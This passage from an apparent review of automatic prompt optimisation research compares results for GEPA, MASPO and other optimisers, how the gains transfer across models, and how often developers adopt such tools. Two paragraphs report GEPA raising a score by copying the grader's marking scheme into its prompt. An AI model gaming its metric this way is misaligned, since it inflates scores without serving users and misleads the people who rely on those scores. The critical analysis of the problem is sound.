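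However, most of their experiments used only 5 training examples, 8 validation examples and 20 test examples, with a search budget of 8. GEPA normally gets hundreds or thousands of rollouts. The results are convincing where the model was already close to perfect, but less so elsewhere.

GEPA did help a stronger model, GPT-6, on one of Yang and Li's tasks, raising its financial analysis score from 0.704 to 0.891. (They report the gain as 0.14, which does not match these scores.) They attribute about a quarter of the gain to GEPA working out the marking scheme from its mistakes and copying it into the prompt, including the warning that "violations score zero". They regard the rest as the result of genuinely better instructions.

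Wang and colleagues tested transfer in the MASPO paper by giving four stronger models prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B.

| Model | Original prompts | Optimised prompts | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8 | 75.9 | 4.1 | 14% |
| GLM-4.6 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 2.2 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 87.1 | 2.2 | 15% |

The gain in points shrinks as the models improve, but the share of errors removed does not, so the gains may be smaller only because the better models had fewer errors to fix. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

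Other studies don't agree on a simple trend. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimisers on eight models. Some models improved and others did not, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists earlier findings that conflict. In one, the benefit of better prompts grew with model size; in another, older prompting techniques sometimes made advanced models worse; and in a third, mid-tier models gained most from an improved harness.

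Stronger models can also be better optimisers. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tests an optimiser called ReAPO on the privacy benchmark PUPA. With separate feedback on quality and on leaked information, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced systems that scored 93.1% and 93.3%. With only a combined score as feedback, GPT-5's score fell to 85.3%, while Opus again reached 93.3%. This was a side experiment, but it suggests that developers using the strongest models may not need to write such detailed feedback functions.

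### Who uses automatic optimisation?

Nie and colleagues begin their paper by observing that only 9% of surveyed agent systems used any automated optimisation. The figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which examined how developers wrote the prompts for 53 deployed agents. Developers wrote 34% of the prompts entirely by hand and 45% by hand with help from a language model. The 9%, about five systems, used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy.

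Nie and colleagues describe the 9% as including "simple LLM-assisted prompt tuning", but the survey counted drafting with a model's help separately. Automated optimisation is therefore rare, but most developers use some AI help. Even if the sample of 53 is representative, the true share could easily be anywhere from 4% to 20%. The survey is also a year old, and it covers prompts, not code. In separate interviews, only one of 20 teams had tried automatic optimisation.

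Nie and colleagues think developers are put off by the hidden choices in setting up automatic optimisation. They point out that good software has been available for some time and has received plenty of attention. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they did not ask developers. The interviews give more direct evidence. Interviewees preferred methods they could understand, control and change quickly. Pan and colleagues only speculate that automatic optimisers would add engineering work.

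Cost is probably a smaller obstacle to optimising prompts than to optimising code. The chess study's 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline tests cost about $800 in total, or less than $6 per run, while the harness search by Gottesman and colleagues cost over $1,000. But optimised prompts can cost more to use, as they did in the chess study for every model except one.

Weak metrics seem a more serious problem. An optimiser needs a score that reflects what users want. Otherwise it can raise the score without serving them, as GEPA did when it copied the marking scheme. A higher average can also hide new mistakes. Mitra and Mahmud track which answers an optimiser fixes and which correct ones it breaks. Giving the optimiser this information reduced the number of answers that changed but did not improve test accuracy. A developer whose customers rely on the existing behaviour might reasonably prefer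 a small manual edit.

Developers may also hesitate because they expect to change models soon. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, found that prompts worked best on the model they were optimised for but often helped other models too. The MASPO and GEPA transfer results are similar, so changing models need not waste the work. The developer still has to test the old prompt on the new model, which requires the same test questions and metric that optimisation needed.
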